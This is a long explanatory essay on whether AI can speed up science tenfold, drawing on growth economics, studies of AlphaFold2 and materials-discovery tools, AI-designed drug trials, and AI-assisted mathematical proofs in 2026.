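# Will AI dramatically accelerate scientific discovery?

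## The claim of a tenfold speed-up and what economic theory says about it

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, look for new materials, write and check code, and, lately, plan and carry out whole research projects. The heads of several AI companies say that AI will fit decades of scientific progress into a few years. The best-known version of the claim is a speed-up of about ten times, so tenfold is a fair threshold for calling the acceleration "dramatic".

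Economists have long debated how much research it takes to produce a given amount of growth, and the research required keeps increasing.

### Why progress takes more and more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity can be measured by dividing growth by research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds that it halves about every 13 years for the US economy as a whole. The paper's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this and related evidence and finds the same pattern in very different fields.

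Growth can hold steady while research productivity falls, because it depends on both the number of researchers and their productivity. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* objects that people outside academic economics have mistaken the fall in productivity for a forecast of stagnation. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 years while their productivity halves, growth stays the same, which is roughly what happened in the United States. The worry is that a country will eventually run out of people to turn into researchers.

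Some economists doubt the finding. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of US firms over 45 years, which found that patents per unit of research input rose. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because firms can file more of them for smaller advances. The OECD attributes the disagreement to how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentages, so a team that adds the same absolute amount every year looks less productive every year.

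### Amodei's argument

The tenfold figure comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. He writes that AI would let biology and medicine make the progress humans would have made over "the next 50-100 years" in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the compressed 21st century.

Amodei's forecast period begins only when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines strictly. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It must also work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. He repeats the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

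How much would such a system speed things up? Amodei borrows a habit of thought from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way a field may or may not gain from more intelligence. He proposes to ask, task by task, about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists five things that can hold them down:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before.
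- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through the law, their habits and the conduct of governments.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions.

He bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on a claim about biology, not on a belief that intelligence can do anything. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that most of the rest follows from these discoveries. He gives three reasons for thinking they could come ten times faster. First, a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they come from skill rather than luck or brute-force experiment.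 Second, many could have come years earlier. Third, the successful projects were often small and run on little money, so funding was not what held them back.

His reasons are suggestive, and he presents the conclusion as a guess. The same names may recur because early success brings students, grants and equipment. His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after first finding it. The example only partly supports him. Francisco Mojica worked out what the CRISPR sequences were for largely by comparing them with genetic databases, and an AI might have done that sooner. But the databases first had to accumulate enough sequences, and it took an experiment, published in 2007, to show that the defence worked.

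Other company heads make similar promises with less argument. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the time needed to design a drug might fall from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. Those ten years include clinical trials, which a better design does not shorten by itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that year that by 2035 anyone should be able to command the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote all three men and point out that optimism helps them raise money. This incentive is a reason to discount the forecasts, but it does not answer Amodei's reasoning.

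### Thinking and waiting

More than a decade earlier, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had argued against the idea that a superhuman AI would solve science's problems within days of its creation. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he calls this mistake "thinkism", the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking hard enough about them. Nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading everything ever written about cells, because the necessary facts are not in the literature. They have to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take calendar time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real system, and that check can go only as fast as the system itself.

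Amodei concedes most of this. His physics example is nearly the same as Kelly's, and Kelly accepts that a super AI would speed science up. They disagree about how long the constraints last. Amodei expects them to hold AI back at first, but he expects AI to then find ways around them, such as replacing animal tests with tests in a dish, building better instruments, and designing a trial system with less paperwork. He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months once the effect was large and the need obvious. He still doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, since some steps need several tries and each try takes time.

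A small formula shows how much the waiting matters. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI accelerates, and s the factor by which it accelerates that share. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law in computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. In a ten-year project, researchers might spend five years reading, designing and analysing, and five years waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI cuts the first five years to nothing, the project still takes five years, so it is only twice as fast, however intelligent the AI becomes.

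| Share of time accelerated (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

For a tenfold gain with s = 100, p has to be about 0.91. In the ten-year project, everything that still runs at the old speed must fit into about eleven months. This slow remainder is a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the speed of the whole project however fast the other steps become.

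The formula describes a single project with sequential steps, but Amodei expects many projects to run at once. Parallel work could raise the number of discoveries per decade tenfold without making any single one much quicker, but it cannot shorten a chain in which each discovery depends on the previous one. Amodei thinks that many of the big discoveries, "perhaps most", are independent of each other. Yet some discoveries on his list depend on others. For instance, mRNA vaccines would hardly exist without cheap ways to read and write genetic sequences. If each discovery in a chain takes four or five years, only about two fit within his time frame. The tenfold claim therefore depends heavily on the length of the typical chain, which nobody has measured.

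### What a tenfold rise in effort would buy

The formula for a single project leaves out what Bloom and colleagues found, that each advance makes the next one harder. Their model puts this in one line:

growth rate of A = constant × research effort × A^(−β)

A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For the whole US economy the estimate is about 3.1, so after TFP doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes between eight and nine times as much research effort.

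If TFP is growing at 1% a year and AI causes a one-time, permanent tenfold increase in research effort, growth jumps to 10% a year and immediately starts to fall.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | TFP (start = 1) | Equivalent years of 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 1.35 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.58 | 46 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.89 | 64 |
| 29 | 1.0% | 2.10 | 74 |

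The row for year ten shows that the first decade brings about 46 years' worth of progress at the old rate, close to the lower end of what Amodei promises. After 29 years, growth is back at 1% and TFP has slightly more than doubled. That slowdown is usually taken as bad news for the optimists, but falling research productivity still allows roughly half a century of progress in one decade. A second such decade is ruled out unless research effort keeps rising.

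To hold growth at 10%, research effort would have to increase by about 31% a year after the initial jump, doubling every two years and three months. No human profession has ever grown that fast for long. The number of copies of an AI system might, for as long as people keep building the chips and power stations to run them. This is the best theoretical reason to think AI could differ from earlier research tools, because it adds to the number of researchers, the term in the equation that population growth limits.

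The calculation generously assumes that ten times the effort gives ten times the growth at once. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, sets out the model with a second exponent, λ, on research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a million copies of the same AI system, trained on the same texts, might well have the same ideas. With λ at 0.5, the tenfold rise in effort initially lifts growth to only 3.2% a year.

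### Weak links

The model also treats research effort as a single uniform input, and AI as a source of more of it. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2020 paper, has since challenged that assumption. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes the economy as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones (the "weak links") limit total output. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3.

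If AI did all the work of today's software industry, about 2% of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 2%. If it did the same for all cognitive labour, estimated at a third of GDP, the gain would be somewhat under a fifth. These results are very sensitive to the elasticity, however. At 0.5, the gain from automating all cognitive labour becomes 50%, and at 0.75, GDP more than triples.

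They then let automation spread over time, in research as well as in production, and run the model forward in two versions:

- If AI continues the pattern of past automation in US private business, annual growth creeps from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need human labour.

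Infinite income is a sign that the model has been pushed beyond the range where its results are meaningful. The useful result is that even in the extreme case, the explosion takes decades, because people have to automate the last weak links first.

Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and its numbers are uncertain. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers across private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

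Optimists object more fundamentally that past automation is a poor guide to AI. A combine harvester only harvests grain, so each new bottleneck required engineers to invent another machine. A general-purpose AI could turn to whatever task was limiting progress, including designing a robot for the next bottleneck. Amodei has this in mind when he describes AI as a "virtual biologist" and not as a tool for analysing data. On this view, the computer-industry version may even be too cautious, since people did most of the work behind that industry's record. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes and expect a mixture.

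The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu had the same disagreement in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Besiroglu's intuition was that once machines can stand in for researchers, more output pays for more researchers, who produce more output, so growth accelerates. Clancy's was that some task always turns out to be hard to automate and limits the pace of growth. They differ on how far gains in some tasks can make up for slow progress in others, and nobody has a good estimate of that for science. Economists also disagree on how to model it. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of four stages of research: finding questions, having ideas, designing tests and running them. Taken literally, this means a tenfold gain in any one stage gives a tenfold gain overall, even if the others don't improve. Yet they too warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold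 back overall progress for a long time, and they would call a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% transformational.

### Whether research is the right place to look

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* questions whether AI will change the world mainly through science. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, starts from American growth accounts, in which output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research perhaps as much again, so together they explain about 20% of the growth. Investment in more and better equipment explains around half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Since the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour,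 automating ordinary work should be worth more than automating research.

One objection is that growth accounts understate the contribution of research because its benefits spread to everyone. Epoch AI estimates that even if research drives all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% increase in research spending raises output by only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour. It does accept that a technology used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which is very large compared with the forecasts above.

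Epoch AI also expects most other jobs to be automated before research jobs. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks a US government survey lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others require manual work, instruments or long coordination with colleagues, and a machine that could do all of that could also do most other jobs. This argument is persuasive for laboratory science, but much less so for fields without a laboratory, such as mathematics, because Epoch AI itself counts proving theorems as abstract reasoning.

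GDP can also understate medical progress. It records what people pay for a medicine, not what the extra years of life are worth to them, and a cheap cure that replaces decades of expensive treatment can even lower it. AI could therefore transform medicine, the main focus of Amodei's claim, and barely change the figures that Epoch AI and Jones and Tonetti work with. This doesn't fully answer Epoch AI's argument, which also covers medical progress. Epoch AI expects most of the acceleration in medicine, too, to come from automating the work around research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

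## What prediction tools have done for proteins, materials and medicines

In a few fields, AI has already removed almost all the work from one step of research, which makes it possible to test the bottleneck argument. One case that economists have studied closely is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### What AlphaFold2 replaced

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes an experiment. Most often they grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at about $100,000 or more and the time at months to years. In half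 a century, laboratories determined around 130,000 different structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids, without an experiment. It compares the chain with related chains from many other organisms. Where two amino acids tend to mutate together, they probably lie close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures uses these clues to predict the position of every amino acid, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a blind contest that biologists hold every two years, the winning programs rarely scored above 40 out of 100 until 2016. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges regard as equal to an experiment. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) notes that AlphaFold2 still fails on disordered proteins.

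In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free, covering almost every human protein, and a year later the collection had grown to over 200 million. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AlphaFold* that the same work would have taken hundreds of millions of years by experiment. This saving in time is not a measure of scientific progress, which has not reached the claimed tenfold speedup.

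Hill and Stein tested whether the release sped up research. It was sudden and unexpected, so they could treat it as a natural experiment, an event that affects some cases and not others. Of some 570,000 proteins in a curated database, about 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. The rest gained a predicted structure almost overnight. If missing structures had been holding biologists back, research on these proteins should have grown faster than research on the 8%.

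### What changed after July 2021

Hill and Stein found that basic research on the previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it likely that the predictions caused the shift. But because the gain is relative, it could reflect biologists moving from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones without making any more discoveries in total.

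Laboratories kept determining protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold2's release, though the program had seemed to make this unnecessary. They deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate as before, and leading journals kept publishing them. Hill and Stein suggest that specialists may simply prefer to continue the work they trained for. Structural biologists give a better reason, which is that the predictions can be wrong or omit shapes that researchers need. A team led by Thomas Terwilliger compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. The program also tends to show a protein in its default state, whereas a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. According to Berkeley Lab, whose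 scientists took part, the team considers the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details.

Crystallographers now routinely use those hypotheses. To interpret X-ray data, they usually start from the structure of a similar protein, and until 2021 that had to be a structure somebody had already solved. By early 2024, when Hill and Stein's data end, researchers were starting from an AlphaFold model for more than half of the structures without a close solved relative. The total still did not rise, most likely because interpreting the data was seldom the slowest step. Researchers must first produce the protein, purify it and get it to crystallise, and most attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, note that even a large American programme built for speed took fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins to a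 structure.

Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins by 2024. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. The margins of error are wide, and companies leave much of this work unpublished. The result still makes sense, because somebody has to show that a protein matters in a disease before chemists look for a molecule that blocks it, and knowing the protein's shape is not enough to show that. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change its pace.

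### Why other studies give different answers

AlphaFold2 predicts some proteins much better than others, and Mohnen and Gans used this difference to study how it affected deposits of protein structures. For each of 530,000 proteins, they measured the share of amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. They then compared growth in deposits after 2021 between proteins where every amino acid met that threshold and proteins where none did. Deposits rose by 41% in the first group relative to the second. Follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins fell by an estimated 31%, though part of that decline had begun before AlphaFold2.

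Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed the same and Mohnen and Gans's finding that the gap widened can both be right. If a laboratory with a fixed staff drops a badly predicted protein and takes up a well predicted one, the total doesn't change, but the gap between the two groups grows. The headline figures also come from an extreme comparison, since hardly any proteins have zero coverage. The differences between the best and worst covered quarters of proteins are 14% for all deposits and 21% for follow-ups.

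The harder dispute is whether AlphaFold2 leads researchers towards unexplored areas or, as Mohnen and Gans think, towards familiar ones. On fully covered proteins, structures showing a new state of a known protein rose by 41%, but structures with a novel fold, an overall shape not yet in the archive, fell by 62%. This shift could affect the next prediction program, which will be trained on today's experiments.

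Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They count a structure as novel if no earlier structure belongs to the same family of similar sequences. The share of projects on novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it levelled off after AlphaFold2. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend.

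The two studies' findings differ partly because they use different baselines. Sun and colleagues compare against a declining trend, so they count a halt in the decline as a gain, and they have to assume that the decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years, so their estimate leaves out anything that helped all proteins equally. But the baselines don't explain all of the conflict. Sun and colleagues find the change mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence, while Mohnen and Gans find fewer new families on those same proteins.

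DeepMind prefers a third figure, an increase of over 40% in novel structures among researchers who use AlphaFold2. It comes from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, who found 49% more first structures for individual users and 44% more for laboratories. The same users published only 2.5% more papers. DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report, according to its *Impacts of AI in Science*. A larger problem is that people who take up AlphaFold2 may be more ambitious or better funded in ways that a publication list does not reveal. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge this, although they matched users to non-users with similar records.

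The studies disagree much more about the direction of research than about its pace. The tool made the step it performs thousands of times faster, but the studies' main estimates of growth in output are in the tens of percent. A few narrower kinds of output more than doubled.

### Crystals that nobody has made

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a neural network that proposes crystals and estimates whether they are stable. It found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 still looked stable when the new crystals were also compared with each other. In its announcement, DeepMind called all 2.2 million the equivalent of nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

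Here, "stable" means only that a compound's calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other compounds containing the same elements in the same proportions, so it has no tendency to break down into them. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It does not show how to make the compound, and a chemist may find that a different one always forms first. A useful material must also conduct, survive damp air and not cost too much, and the calculation does not test for any of these.

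In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were obvious variations on known crystals, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most uses. They object more to calling the compounds "materials" than to the physics. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, so the predictions are often correct.

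The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to try to make predicted materials by mixing powders, heating them and analysing the product. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, whereas the predictions had the atoms in an ordered arrangement. The predictions were calculated at absolute zero, so they missed the disorder that heat favours. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a human could analyse the samples better, but that the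 aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. His reply is fair on speed, but it does not support the claim that the materials were new, and a fast laboratory that misidentifies its products creates work for the people who check them.

Newer tools start from the property that engineers want. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with a chosen property, such as stiffness. The team had one made, and its measured stiffness came within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that this compound, too, was the ordered version of a disordered one known for decades. An MIT student's study seemed to show that such tools speed up materials research in industry, but MIT no longer backs it.

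### Where the years go in making a drug

A drug company's schedule shows how much time better prediction could save. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug maker Eli Lilly, gives typical figures. The figures are old, but their proportions are still useful.

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
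| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I trial: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II trial: first signs of benefit | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III trial: proof in a large group | 2.5 | 70% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.5 | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years. If AI found a perfect molecule instantly, nine years would remain, and development would be 1.5 times as fast. If it also replaced the animal tests, development would be 1.7 times as fast. Hassabis's hope of designing a drug in months concerns the first row.

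Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is the best-known test of that hope. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It had a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months, which saves three years on the schedule above. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the first trial to look for a benefit, in 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was mainly a test of safety, and groups this small can differ by chance.

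Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by Takeda, has much stronger evidence behind it. In a Phase II trial with 259 patients, about two thirds of those on the two highest doses saw their symptoms fall by at least 75%, against 6% on placebo. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in two Phase III trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition, since its makers relied heavily on physics simulations alongside machine learning. They also chose a target that other companies had already shown to work. Recursion had no such proven target for REC-994, an existing compound that its AI-based screening had picked out for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early hints of benefit from a trial with 62 patients faded in longer follow-up, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

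Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results for AI-discovered molecules across the industry in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In Phase I, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, four of ten did, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI helps chemists make safer molecules. They don't yet show that it helps chemists pick the right disease mechanism to target.

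### The patient as the hard part

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline, has made this argument for years. In *AI and Drug Discovery: Attacking the Right Problems* (2021), he points out that most drugs that fail in human trials do so because they don't help patients or because they harm them, and researchers find that out only by giving them to people. Getting a drug to trial faster therefore reveals these problems earlier but doesn't prevent them.

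Jack Scannell, who has studied the drug industry's productivity, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, chemists became far faster at making and testing molecules. Scannell and Jim Bosley offer an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Companies use cells, animals and other stand-ins for patients to choose from a huge pool of candidates. If a stand-in predicts human results poorly, a larger pool mostly yields more candidates that do well in mice and fail in people. In their model, raising the correlation between the stand-in's results and human results by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times more candidates.

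Unlike drug developers, weather forecasters have plenty of data and learn within days whether they were right. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), DeepMind's hurricane model is as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead.

Scannell's arithmetic also supports the optimists' best reply, which is that if prediction matters most, an AI that predicted human responses slightly better would be worth more than any amount of faster chemistry. Better targets raise success rates. Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetics links its target to the disease. AI could search for such links on a large scale, and the basic research that AlphaFold2 has encouraged may turn up more targets.

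Higher success rates can increase the number of new medicines only so far, though. Multiplying the last four rows of the table gives a 12% chance that a drug entering its first trial will be approved. If every drug succeeded, the same number of trials would yield about 8.5 times as many medicines. To get beyond that, companies would have to run more trials, and each drug would still spend years in them unless trials became faster.

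Some clinical trials could be faster. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors enrolled COVID patients in ordinary hospitals using very short forms and followed them through routine health records. The trial began in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown, with 6,425 patients, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. It was quick partly because the main outcome was death within 28 days. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia could use similarly short forms, but they would still have to wait for participants to age.

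Other delays come from a lack of funding rather than from biology. Scientists created the first malaria vaccine in 1987, but the World Health Organization recommended it for wide use only in 2021. *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (Dattani, Glennerster and Haria, *Works in Progress*, 2023) attributes much of the delay to waiting for money, because the people who needed the vaccine could not pay much for it. The article proposes that donors promise in advance to buy a vaccine that works, so that companies have a reason to pay for the trials.

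Niko McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025) that for Amodei's forecast to come true, biologists will have to run experiments much faster and collect much better data. Part of the delay comes from routine steps such as copying DNA, which biologists usually do by putting it into *E. coli* and leaving the bacteria to grow overnight. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, while the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* takes about half that time. Switching, which doesn't require AI, would save hours on a step that laboratories repeat constantly.

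## AI systems that do the research themselves

AlphaFold2 and GNoME each automated one step of research, and people did the rest. Newer AI systems choose an approach, carry it out and interpret the results. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from case reports, in which a company or research team describes a success. A sound case report proves that something is possible, but even a large number of them can't show how often the systems fail or how much faster a field is moving, because few teams publish their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that they had tried other major problems without success. Outsiders can't calculate a success rate without a count of those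 failed attempts.

### Three proofs in one autumn

Mathematics has the strongest cases. In the autumn of 2026, AI proved three famous statements:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture** (OpenAI, 6 October). It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problems that computer scientists think no fast algorithm can solve.
- **The existence of four-dimensional quantum Yang–Mills theory** (OpenAI, 26 October). This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined. A related problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.
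- **The Riemann hypothesis** (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with the company's model Claude, 20 November).

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. There are 25 of them up to 100, and they get rarer further on, at irregular intervals. A formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many lie below any number x. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the size of such errors depends on where another function, the zeta function, equals zero. He suspected that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If they do, then for all but small x the error stays below

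√x × ln x / 8π

which is about 550 for a million. Computers had confirmed trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, and only a proof covers them all.

Alpöge, an expert working with Claude, decided where to look. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

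He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean checkers within a day. For the proof to be wrong, all of those checkers would need to have unnoticed bugs, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. People also have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but that is much less work than reading the proof. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the result the next day.

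Nobody can yet explain why the proof works. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### How fast mathematics is moving

Experts had not expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line.

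But hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI provided the answer only slightly sooner than it would have come anyway.

The seven Millennium Prize problems give a rough measure of how much AI speeds up research. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of them in 2000, and people solved one in the next 25 years. Between September and November 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, the Riemann hypothesis and half of the Yang–Mills problem. That is far more than a tenfold speed-up. But this measure overstates the speed-up, because companies choose famous problems as showpieces and mathematicians took generations to accumulate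 those problems.

Progress in matrix multiplication supports the same conclusion. Multiplying two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers, by the school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen cut the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and half a century of human work then brought it to about 2.37. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as the most famous problem in his field.

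Some of these results have no practical use so far. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use throughout signal processing. The new method beats a limit that had stood since the 1960s, but only by replacing log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", so the speedup would be too small to notice on any real computer.

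### Why mathematics came first

Checking a proof written in Lean takes almost no compute. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so only the checker has to be reliable. A Google DeepMind team tested this approach in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026). Even a basic system that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean could repeat the team's successes on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

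AI has also helped make proofs easier to check. Translating a large proof into Lean used to take teams of volunteers, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the result is new. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. Seven months later, he helped verify that another OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) describes both events.

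### What mathematicians make of it

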